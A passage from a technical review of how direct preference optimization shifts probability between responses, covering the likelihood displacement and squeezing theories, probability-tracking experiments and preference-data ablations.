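In real models, which predict one token at a time, the downward push on the rejected response can still be much larger than the upward push on the chosen one if the chosen response consists of tokens the model expects and the rejected one contains surprises. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so a token with probability 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, and one with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. This push never exceeds one, because in a softmax the derivative of a small probability shrinks along with the probability. The stronger claim by Im and colleagues, that a token's contribution to the gradient is inversely proportional to its probability, therefore does not hold for the token's own logit.

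The pushes also last a long time when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight $w$ starts at 0.5 and is still 0.2 when the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of a million.

### Similar responses

Razin and colleagues trace likelihood displacement to the vectors a language model uses to choose tokens. The model turns the prompt and the tokens so far into one vector, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary also has a vector, the unembedding $W_v$. The token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_v, h\rangle$, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way.

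Take a pair in which each response is a single token. The gradient of the margin with respect to $h$ is $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, so a training step moves $h$ in that direction. This changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary, depending on how its unembedding lines up with the difference. Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability of the chosen token has a more negative rate of change the larger this quantity is:

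$$\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle \;+ \sum_{v \neq y^+,\, y^-} \pi_\theta(v \mid x)\,\langle W_v,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The inner product on the left measures how similar the chosen and rejected tokens are. The sum measures how much the same movement of $h$ favours the other tokens, weighted by their current probability. A large value does not guarantee that the chosen token's probability falls, because other terms in the derivative raise it.

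Their second theorem identifies which tokens gain probability. Apart from an amount common to all of them, the log-probability of any other token changes in proportion to $\langle W_v, W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$. When $W_{y^+}$ and $W_{y^-}$ are similar, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, so the difference can point in a direction largely unrelated to the chosen token, or even away from it.

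An invented example shows how probability can shift to a token of opposite meaning. Suppose one coordinate of the unembeddings represents agreement, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2, and the three tokens are identical in all other coordinates. Training prefers No to Never. No's vector minus Never's is +1 on the agreement coordinate and zero elsewhere. Moving $h$ by this difference raises the logit of Yes by 1, lowers that of No by 1 and lowers that of Never by 2. If No starts with a probability of 0.90 and the other two with 0.05 each, the step leaves No at 0.70, Never at 0.01 and Yes at 0.29. The margin between No and Never has risen by 1, which lowers the loss, but the model has become almost six times as likely to answer Yes. The example keeps the unembeddings fixed, whereas in the theorem they are also trained, which favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues observed this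 kind of shift from No to Yes in a real model.

Longer responses add another link. All positions in a text use the same unembeddings, so lowering a token at one position in the rejected response also changes the logits at every position in the chosen one. The size of the effect depends on the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the two positions. The full theorem for long responses sums these inner products over all pairs of positions, with coefficients between −2 and 2 that depend on the model's next-token predictions. Razin and colleagues found most of the coefficients to be positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

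$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\; \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the response. The score is the inner product of the summed hidden embeddings of the two responses, minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. It is positive when the rejected sum extends further in the direction of the chosen sum than the chosen sum does. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood.

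The score reflects the length of the rejected response as well as similarity in meaning. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products (over 99 per cent for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version when they filter data.

The theory implies that the near-ties produced by forced-choice labelling may be the pairs that displace the most probability, because two good answers to the same prompt are more likely to resemble each other than a good answer and a bad one. It is harder to derive whether this displacement does harm. Razin and colleagues give a formula for how the probability of any response changes, but they say it is difficult to describe which kinds of long responses will gain probability.

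Their proofs treat every hidden embedding as a parameter that training can adjust directly, whereas a real network can change one only by changing weights that affect many others. They also assume very small training steps, and the main theorems cover a single training pair. An extension to larger datasets shows that additional pairs can lower the probability of a chosen response further. This happens when a response chosen for one prompt is rejected for another, but it can also happen when the pairs share no responses.

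### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) bases its explanation on how the softmax behaves when training pushes down an output that is already unlikely. This explanation does not require the responses to be similar.

Suppose a model chooses among four possible next tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and training pushes down the last one. The gradient of that token's log-probability is one minus its probability with respect to its own logit, and minus the corresponding token's probability with respect to each other logit. A step of size 1 against this gradient changes the four logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.08 and −0.98. The other three logits all rise, but the most likely token's logit rises by far the most. Applying the softmax to the new logits gives the probabilities in the second column of this table.

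| Starting probability | After pushing down the 0.02 token | After pushing down the 0.70 token | After a DPO step preferring the 0.20 token to the 0.02 token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.806 | 0.596 | 0.526 |
| 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.281 | 0.408 |
| 0.08 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.006 |

The penalised token's probability falls by only 0.016 because it was already low. The two middle tokens, which training never penalised, lose 0.090 together. The most likely token gains all the probability that the other three lose. If the middle tokens begin acceptable answers and the top token begins a bad one, this is over-penalisation. If the top token also begins a good answer, average quality may improve while variety shrinks.

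For small steps, an unpenalised token's probability rises only if it exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the probability of the penalised token. In the example, that threshold is 0.537 − 0.02, or about 0.52, and only the most likely token exceeds it. The threshold is higher when the distribution is more peaked, because the sum of squares is larger, and when the penalised token is less likely, because less is subtracted. Both effects match trends that Ren and Sutherland describe. When training instead pushes down the 0.70 token, the threshold is negative and all three other tokens become more likely, as the third column shows.

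The proof of this effect covers logistic regression, where each logit can move independently, and applying it to DPO takes further analysis. DPO pushes the rejected response down and the chosen response up. If the chosen and rejected tokens are in the same softmax, the parts of the two gradients that affect other tokens' logits cancel. The last column shows that after a step of size 1, the chosen token's probability doubles and the most likely token loses probability instead of gaining it.

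The squeezing in the second column therefore requires the two pushes to act in different places. This soon happens in real responses, because once the chosen and rejected texts diverge, the model predicts each later token of the rejected response from a context that never occurs in the chosen one. Only the downward push applies there directly. Other continuations of the rejected text, some of them perhaps acceptable, lose probability to the one the model already rates most likely.

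To reach the chosen response, the effect has to carry over from one context to another. Ren and Sutherland describe this with a general formula for one training step. For a single predicted token, after an update on an example $x_u$, the log-probabilities in another context $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

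where $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{G}$ is the residual, the difference between the model's prediction and the training signal. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a change in one context carries over to another, and $\mathcal{A}$ applies the softmax normalisation. For DPO there are two such contributions, one from each response, with opposite signs. The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. That is a weaker condition than a constant kernel, but it is still an assumption. They also warn that the effect becomes more complicated when upward and downward pushes interact along a whole text.

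*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to residuals that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves steeply. In ordinary supervised training, the residual shrinks as the model learns. When training pushes a token's probability down, the residual grows, because the prediction moves further from that token. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon, but the table gives a reason to distinguish them. Squeezing raises the chosen token's probability when that token is also the most likely one.

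Squeezing is also relevant to the comparison with PPO. PPO penalises responses the model has recently generated, which tend to be likely ones. Ren and Sutherland note that its loss avoids a large downward push on responses whose probability is already small. Their formula does not apply directly to PPO, so this is an observation about the loss, not a result about training with it.

### When a listed response should rise

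Kim and colleagues give a condition for the direction in which DPO pushes a response that appears in the data. They compare two probabilities that the response beats a competitor drawn from the dataset. The true winning probability, $P_w(y \mid x)$, comes from the annotators' preferences. The model-implied one, $P_{w,\theta}(y \mid x)$, comes from putting the model's implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. Their theorem states that after one training step

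$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y \mid x) > \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x) \quad\text{if}\quad P_w(y \mid x) > P_{w,\theta_t}(y \mid x)$$

and that the response falls if the inequality runs the other way. A response that wins 40 per cent of its comparisons rises if the model implies 30 per cent and falls if it implies 50. At the start of training every implied probability is 50 per cent, so the gap between the two equals the score $s(y)$ in the decomposition by Guo and colleagues. The two analyses agree that DPO's first push depends on whether a response wins more than half of its comparisons. An acceptable answer that usually meets better ones starts by falling.

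Acceptable rejected responses fare worse with real data because most responses appear in only one pair, which gives a rejected response a recorded winning share of zero. The model's implied probability is always above zero, so the theorem predicts that the response's likelihood will fall at every step, however good the response is. By the same logic, the likelihood of a chosen response with a winning share of one should always rise. Likelihood displacement contradicts this prediction. Kim and colleagues attribute it partly to semantic correlation, where an update for one pair also affects similar responses in other pairs, and the combined effect can be the opposite of the intended one.

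The proof omits that spillover because it updates the model's value for each response separately. It therefore concludes that training leaves responses outside the dataset unchanged. In general this cannot be exactly true, since the probabilities must still sum to one after those of the chosen and rejected responses change by different amounts. The theorem is best read as describing the direct effect of training on a response, before the effects of other responses are included.

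### Where the explanations conflict

According to Kim and colleagues' theorem, training on a single pair, the simplest case, raises the probability of the chosen response, but according to Razin and colleagues' theorem it may lower it. The difference comes from interactions that Kim and colleagues' proof omits.

Ren and Sutherland consider most of their conclusions about squeezing consistent with those of Razin and colleagues about similarity, and leave the remaining discrepancy to future work. Much of it comes from different assumptions about the kernel. In the table above, every logit moves independently. If the hidden embedding and the unembeddings are the trainable parameters, as in the similarity theory, the kernel for a single token is instead $WW^\top + \|h\|^2 I$, where $W$ stacks all the unembeddings and $I$ is the identity matrix. The $\|h\|^2 I$ part moves logits independently,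 and the $WW^\top$ part makes the logits of tokens with similar unembeddings move together. The two mechanisms can therefore operate at once, and which one dominates depends on the model.

The similarity and squeezing mechanisms can still predict opposite changes. In the invented example with No, Never and Yes, the similarity mechanism moves probability from No to Yes. Squeezing alone, applied to Never at 0.05, would raise No, because No is the most likely token, and would lower Yes. Where the lost probability goes matters more than the fall itself for deciding whether a model over-penalises good answers, and the theories largely disagree about this. Under squeezing, it goes to the model's most likely output. Under similarity, it goes to whatever aligns with the difference between the two responses. In the analysis by Pipano and colleagues, it goes to the unlisted response with the highest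 reward, and according to Yan and colleagues, it goes to unseen responses at random.

They also differ on which training data are dangerous. Ren and Sutherland see the risk in rejected responses that the model would hardly ever write, which are common in off-policy data. Yan and colleagues also expect on-policy data to be safer, because a rejected response's probability takes longer to collapse when it starts high. Under the similarity theory, however, on-policy sampling has a drawback, because two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often alike. Razin and colleagues made models less likely to refuse unsafe requests by training them with on-policy pairs, and in most of those pairs both responses were refusals.

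## Experiments that track the probability of individual responses

To see how training moves probability between responses, researchers compute the log-probabilities of the same responses at intervals during training. They can track every possible response in a very small model, but only the responses they think to check in a real language model.

### Very small models

Yan and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network to pick one of ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were used as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appeared in a preference pair. The network started with a probability of 0.12 for each of the eight paired responses, which left 0.04 for the two unseen ones combined. Early in the 500 epochs (passes through the training data), the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later, the chosen responses also became less likely,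 while the unseen ones became more likely. The chosen responses presumably lost probability because the network shares weights across prompts and responses, since DPO would not lower their probability if each response had an independent score.

The starting value of 0.12 imitates on-policy data. In three other runs, Yan and colleagues started the chosen responses, the rejected responses or both at 0.02 to imitate off-policy data. The effect was relatively mild in the fully on-policy run, where the probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6 and little probability reached the unseen responses. Yan and colleagues warn that the toy model exaggerates the effect, because real DPO training usually makes one pass through the data, while this network is trained on the same few pairs hundreds of times. The unseen responses are neither good nor bad, so their gain in probability does not indicate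 a change in quality.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, used another small model to test whether the squeezing effect still occurs when every downward push on probability is paired with an upward one, as in DPO. The model has a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicts each token from the one before it. Ren drew both the chosen and the rejected sequences at random, so the data favoured no token. When training only pushed up the probability of the chosen sequences, the model's predictions became flatter. When it also pushed down the probability of the rejected sequences with equal strength, the predictions became more peaked, with probability concentrated on tokens that were already likely.

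So squeezing can occur despite the pairing. The experiment is harsher than DPO in one respect, because its pushes stay at full strength, while DPO's weaken as the margin grows.

### Real models with one-token answers

Razin and colleagues used real language models but kept the task almost as simple. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model answers in a single token whether it agrees. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token before and after its largest fall during training, and lists notable tokens whose probability rose. A dot marks a leading space, which makes a word a separate token.

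| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gaining tokens, similar meaning | Gaining tokens, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | ·Yes, ·yes | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | ·No | Yes, ·Yes, ·yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | ·Yes, ·yes | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, ·No | yes, Yeah |
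| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, ·yes, ·Yes | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, ·Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03 for Llama's "Yes", appears harmless because the notable gains went to other ways of writing "yes". OLMo's "No" fell by a little less, but the gains included three tokens for the opposite answer. Judged only by the probability of the chosen token, the Llama case would wrongly seem worse than the OLMo case.

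Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the chosen and rejected tokens expressed the same view, such as "No" and "Never". The similarity theory predicts this pattern. Someone who accepts the chosen answer in such a pair would probably also accept the rejected one. Even in these pairs, some of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "no", so the probability of the chosen token fell more than the probability of the answer it expresses.

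Other researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on limited model capacity, on interference between many training examples or on the supervised stage before DPO. The first two are unlikely to explain it in an experiment with a single prompt and one-token answers. Razin and colleagues also found similar falls in likelihood when they skipped the supervised stage and when they replaced the DPO loss with IPO.

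### Full-length responses and their paraphrases

Full-length responses have too many alternatives to list, and many studies track only the two responses in each pair. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, researchers trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies.

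| Epoch | Average log-probability, chosen | Average log-probability, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The model trained on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs and could have memorised the chosen responses, yet they became less likely. More than half of the fall came in the first 100 epochs. These figures do not measure what happened to good responses outside the pairs.

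Ren and Sutherland studied that question by tracking paraphrases. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each training set held 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For each of 500 of those pairs, they assembled 14 kinds of response, from close rewrites of the chosen response to random strings of words. They measured the average log-probability of each kind repeatedly during training.

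The experiment used ChatGPT to rewrite every chosen and rejected response in two ways. For one rewrite, ChatGPT was told to keep the meaning but change the wording as much as possible. For the other, it was told to keep the format but change the meaning as much as possible. Only the rewrite that keeps the meaning is meant to represent an acceptable response that appears in no preference pair.

The instructions did not always make the two kinds of rewrite differ as intended. In a published example, a user wants to get rid of a cigarette smell and the chosen reply asks what happened. The rewrite meant to preserve the reply's meaning and the one meant to change it both ask for more details about the smell. It is therefore unsurprising that the two kinds of rewrite behaved alike in training.

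Under DPO with this off-policy data, the rejected response lost probability faster than its rewrites, which lost it faster than the two rewrites of the chosen response. Those two lost probability at a similar speed, and faster than the chosen response. Ren and Sutherland report the same ordering on both datasets and across models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In these runs, the probability of the chosen response rose at first and fell only later.

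Part of this ordering follows from spillover between similar texts. Training pushes up the probability of the chosen response directly and that of its rewrites only weakly, and it pushes down the probability of the rejected response and its rewrites in the same way. But Ren and Sutherland argue that spillover is too weak to explain why the probability of almost every response they tracked fell so fast. Even random strings of words, which resemble neither response, became much less likely.

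Supervised fine-tuning also lowers the probability of paraphrases. When Ren and Sutherland trained on the chosen responses alone, the probability of the rewrites rose slightly and then declined. Raising the probability of one exact wording takes probability from all the others, so some loss among paraphrases is normal even when training does not push any response down. In one experiment, they ran ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning and then switched to DPO at the same learning rate. The probability of most tracked responses fell much faster after the switch. The drop under DPO was also faster after ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning than after one. This fits the squeezing theory, which predicts a stronger effect when the model's predictions are already peaked.

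### What rose instead

The probability that all these responses lost must have moved to other responses, so Ren and Sutherland checked whether the model's own top predictions had gained probability. At each position in the chosen response, they gave the model the prompt and the preceding chosen text, and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The sum of these values rose from about −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen response by about 40, from −130 to −90.

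In what Ren and Sutherland call a greedy response, the model predicts each token from the preceding text of the chosen response, not from its own earlier picks. The model would therefore not write this sequence itself, and Ren notes that it need not even be grammatical. The summed log-probability is better read as a measure of how peaked the predictions have become. For a response of 100 tokens, a rise from −113 to −63 would raise the geometric mean probability of the top token from 0.32 to 0.53.

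This measure also helps to show where the chosen response loses probability. Where the chosen token is the model's top prediction, it contributes equally to the response's log-probability and to the sum of top predictions, so the gap between the two comes entirely from positions where the model ranks another token higher. DPO widened this gap, which means that the top predictions at those positions gained probability relative to the chosen tokens. The log-probabilities cannot show whether this is harmful, because that depends on whether the top prediction begins a good continuation.

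The peaking also occurred outside the text of chosen responses. When Ren built a similar sequence along a string of random words, the log-probability of that sequence rose steadily during DPO.

### How close this comes to showing over-penalisation

Ren and Sutherland's experiment is the closest test so far of whether DPO lowers the probability of acceptable responses that appear in no preference pair, because it tracks rewrites that keep the chosen response's meaning. If the chosen response is acceptable, a faithful rewrite of it should be too. No annotator rejected the rewrites, and the loss does not include them, so the drop in their probability is a side effect of training on other texts. The rejected responses are also relevant, since the paper describes them as less preferred "but still reasonable".

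Over-penalisation also requires that equally good responses do not gain the probability that the tracked responses lose, and these experiments do not show whether that is the case. A log-probability of −130 corresponds to a probability below $10^{-56}$. The tracked responses together hold almost none of the model's probability, so each could become a million times less likely while the total for acceptable answers stayed the same. The model might have shifted to other good wordings. Ruling that out would require sampling answers from the model and judging them.

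No human judged the rewrites either, and it is a problem that they all came from ChatGPT. In the supervised experiments, training on one ChatGPT text strongly affected the probability of other ChatGPT texts, regardless of their meaning. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the model recognises a shared style. Some of the fall under DPO may therefore reflect a move away from ChatGPT's style, which would be weak evidence about acceptable answers in general. The published curves also average over 500 probes, so large falls in some long responses could hide rises in others.

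The training was also unusual in that it ran for eight epochs over 5,000 pairs. This takes as many updates as one pass over 40,000 pairs, but the model sees each pair eight times. The probability of the chosen response fell only after an initial rise, so a shorter run might have ended before the decline. Ren and Sutherland also did not track paraphrases under on-policy DPO, because its training responses change between rounds, which makes a fixed set of probes hard to interpret. Their result is strongest for long training of small models on other models' text.

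### A replication with computer programs

Code allows a firmer standard of acceptability because researchers can run it. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracking experiment on DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and the 0.5B and 1.5B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. It used 2,500 training examples and 500 probes for each of two tasks, one on correctness and one on efficiency.

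The problems came from APPS, a public collection of programming exercises. Yin and colleagues combined its human solutions with new ones from three larger code models, and kept the 120,833 programs that passed all the available tests. For the efficiency task, they counted the processor instructions each program used and paired the most efficient solution to each problem with the least efficient one. Nearly every rejected program is therefore slow but correct, and would be acceptable to someone who only needs a working program.

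Yin and colleagues also tracked the probability of programs that were more or less efficient than the chosen one. DPO made all of these programs less likely, along with the chosen and rejected programs, and made the sequence of top predictions more likely. The probability of the rejected programs and their close variants fell most. Supervised fine-tuning made the chosen program more likely and the rest less likely. When the researchers ran DPO after supervised fine-tuning, the probability of the chosen program still fell.

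The most informative result is that training made the more efficient programs less likely, even though they were better than the chosen program by the standard used to assign the labels. If these programs came from the tested pool, they were also correct, so this evidence does not depend on whether a chatbot preserved the meaning of a sentence. It supports the claim that DPO can lower the probability of unlisted responses that are preferable to the chosen one, not just acceptable.

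It still leaves open whether other correct programs became more likely instead. Two of the three models also appear in the paper's main experiment on correctness, which measured the share of problems that at least one of five attempts solved. After DPO, this share fell from 8.6 to 8.0 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a difference of three problems out of 500, and rose from 9.4 to 11.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B. Known good programs therefore became less likely in both models, while results got slightly worse in one and improved in the other.

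### Later and larger models

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports similar measurements for Pythia-410M, the smallest of the Pythia models that Ren and Sutherland trained. Standard DPO on Anthropic-HH lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while raising that of the model's top predictions by 5.85. These changes are in the same directions as those Ren and Sutherland found, but the gain in the top predictions is far below their figure of about 50, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

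None of these studies tracked paraphrases or other full-length alternatives in a model with more than 2.8 billion parameters. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, used DPO to train a much larger model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which takes images as well as text. They trained it on 10,000 image captioning examples and compared its predictions on 1,000 other examples before and after training.

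The total variation distance between the two sets of predictions, the share of probability that moved between outputs, was about 0.45. In the plotted examples, DPO often put more than 80 per cent of the probability on the top token. The model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25, so its confidence rose more than its accuracy.

These results suggest that DPO can make predictions much more peaked in a large model too. They are less informative about acceptable responses, because Zhang and colleagues tracked distributions over tokens rather than particular captions. Many captions can describe the same picture well, so when the top token has over 80 per cent of the probability, some good captions are probably rarer, but that token may also begin a good caption. The starting model had also been through a supervised stage designed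 to keep its predictions flat, so DPO may have had more room to sharpen them than in an ordinary training run.

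## Ablations of the preference data

Tracking probabilities shows which responses become less likely, but not which feature of the data is responsible. To find out, researchers keep the loss fixed and change the preference pairs. If rejecting acceptable responses does serious harm, models should get worse as the rejected responses get better or more similar to the chosen ones. Most results don't fit that prediction, although nearly every change to the pairs alters several properties of the data at once.

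### Similar pairs

Razin and colleagues tested whether the CHES score, their measure of how similarly the model represents a pair's two responses, predicts which pairs cause likelihood displacement. They scored every pair in UltraFeedback and took five subsets of 512 pairs each, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. They then trained a model with DPO on each subset three times and measured the change in the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses.

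The ranking by CHES score matched the ranking by displacement exactly in models from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell further at higher score percentiles and rose on the lowest-scoring pairs. Results were similar on another preference dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with the IPO loss. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) nor the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings predicted displacement. The chosen responses became more likely in almost every subset selected by those two measures.

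Since a longer rejected response also tends to raise the score, the experiment does not separate the effect of similar content from that of a difference in length. The pairs it identifies cause displacement, but they do not necessarily make a model's answers worse.

The number of pairs also affects how likely the chosen responses become. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response and another with a similar meaning became more likely. After one step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

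### Minimal revisions

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, recommend making the two responses as alike as possible. They argue that when the responses differ in many ways, the model cannot learn which difference made one better. In their method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), the model being trained generates the rejected response, and a stronger model lightly revises it to produce the chosen one.

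They compared CLAIR with three other ways of building pairs, using the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser. The table gives the change in accuracy after DPO on two sets of questions from MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Accuracy before training was about 41 per cent. Each run lasted 18 epochs, and each cell shows the result for the best checkpoint, with the mean of all 18 checkpoints in brackets. Word overlap is the share of the tokens in a pair that occur in both responses.

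| Chosen response | Rejected response | Word overlap | June 2024 questions | August 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision (CLAIR) | Model's own | 43% | +0.55 (−1.68) | +5.05 (+2.77) |
| Better of two by the model | Worse of the two | 39% | +4.00 (+0.56) | +5.20 (+2.71) |
| Better of two by other models | Worse of the two | 18% | +1.10 (−0.74) | +4.30 (+2.85) |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer | Model's own | 24% | −5.00 (−6.94) | −3.10 (−4.40) |

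The best evidence for keeping differences between chosen and rejected responses minimal comes from comparing revisions with fresh answers. The model in training wrote the rejected response, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen one, either by revising the rejected response or by answering from scratch. The best checkpoint trained on revisions scored 5.6 points higher on the June questions and 8.2 points higher on the August ones than the best trained on fresh answers. But under DPO, training on the revisions (CLAIR) did not beat training on pairs of the model's own answers. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points came from combining CLAIR with an anchored loss, which separately raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

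This does not contradict the CHES experiment. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured similarity by word overlap and edit distance, and edit distance is one of the measures that failed to predict displacement. CLAIR pairs might even have low CHES scores, because a longer chosen response tends to lower the score and the revision in the published example is longer than the original. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and a model can answer more questions correctly while its chosen responses become less likely. If close revisions do cause displacement under DPO, they should work better with a loss that keeps the chosen response's probability from falling, as they did.

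### Better and worse rejected responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the quality of one response in each preference pair while holding the other fixed. The study gathered five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on the 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. Before DPO, the win rate was 12.7 per cent.

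| Quality of the varied response | Chosen fixed at best, rejected varied | Rejected fixed at worst, chosen varied |
|---|---|---|
| Best | – | 36.5 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Worst | 36.5 | – |

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that results do not vary consistently with the quality of the rejected one. Changing the chosen response moved the win rate by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 points for changing the rejected one. Even when the rejected response was the second best of five, DPO nearly tripled the starting win rate.

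The UltraFeedback figures are slightly less reassuring. As the rejected response improves from worst to high, the win rate falls at every step. So do the scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (from 64.8 to 62.5), and on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions (from 77.4 to 76.0). Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset with 4,603 prompts, shows no such pattern. Rejecting better responses may therefore harm performance slightly, but the declines could simply be due to a weaker training signal, because the reward model is more likely to misrank two responses of similar quality.

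Improving only the chosen response also widens its gap over the rejected one, so the researchers built further datasets to separate quality from gap. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, raising the average chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 raised the win rate from 24.3 to 33.0 per cent. With a gap of about 1.4 points, raising the chosen score from −6.59 to −3.56 raised the win rate from 21.3 to 28.4 per cent. Because the gap was held steady, the rejected scores also rose, by about 2.1 and 3.2 points respectively.

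They also kept the chosen responses identical and swapped only the rejected ones. Using better rejected responses narrowed the gap from 3.54 to 1.92 and lowered the win rate by 1.4 points. Using worse ones widened the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 and raised the win rate by 0.8 points. Of these experiments, this is the cleanest test of whether the quality of the rejected responses matters, and the effect is small.

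### Two good responses or two poor ones

He and colleagues report the largest effect that seems to count against the harm hypothesis. They sorted pairs into three groups by the chosen response's score on their 0-to-9 scale: at least 8, exactly 7, and at most 6. They matched the distribution of score gaps across the groups, so a high-scoring pair might be 9 against 7 and a low-scoring one 3 against 1. Ordinary DPO on the high-scoring pairs beat DPO on the low-scoring pairs by 9.35 points on average across benchmarks, and by 17.1 points on Arena-Hard.

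Matching the gaps rules out the explanation that the high-scoring pairs simply had clearer winners. It also means that chosen and rejected quality rise together, so the result does not isolate the effect of better rejected responses. The low-scoring group was also at a disadvantage because its chosen responses scored at most 6, while the starting model's own responses averaged 6.69 in the pool from which the pairs came. By the scoring model's standard, much of that group trained the model towards answers worse than those it already wrote. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warn that if a model's answers typically deserve 9 out of 10, raising the probability of responses that deserve 8 can make the model worse.

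The figure of 9.35 also depends on the comparison with poor pairs. When He and colleagues started from a recipe that already selected pairs with moderate gaps and also required a high score for the chosen response, the average rose by only 1.36 points, from 42.60 to 43.96.

The results still rule out a strong version of the harm hypothesis, that rejecting acceptable responses must make a model worse. In pairs built by the complete recipe, every rejected response is decent, scoring between 5 and 7. DPO on 14,000 such pairs raised the average across five benchmarks from 34.03 to 45.68, so any effect it had on the probability of those responses did not prevent a large overall gain.

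Two further comparisons support this finding. Training on pairs with score gaps of 2 or 3 beat training on pairs with gaps of at least 4 by 5.42 points, even though a gap of 4 guarantees that the rejected response scores no more than 5. The researchers matched these groups in size but not in absolute score, so the quality of the chosen responses may also have differed. Prompts on which five models' responses received similar scores also produced better models than prompts with widely spread scores, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. However, smaller gaps were not always better, as a gap of 1 did worse than a gap of 2 or 3 by 1.29 points.

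### Adding ties

A tie is the extreme case, in which the rejected response is as good as the chosen one, so the label carries almost no information. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of training with DPO on ties as if they were ordinary pairs. For Chinese-to-English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from the model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the marginally better one labelled as chosen. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They built a much smaller French-to-English dataset in the same way. For summarisation, they used the ties described earlier, which were identified by their small margins under a DPO model.

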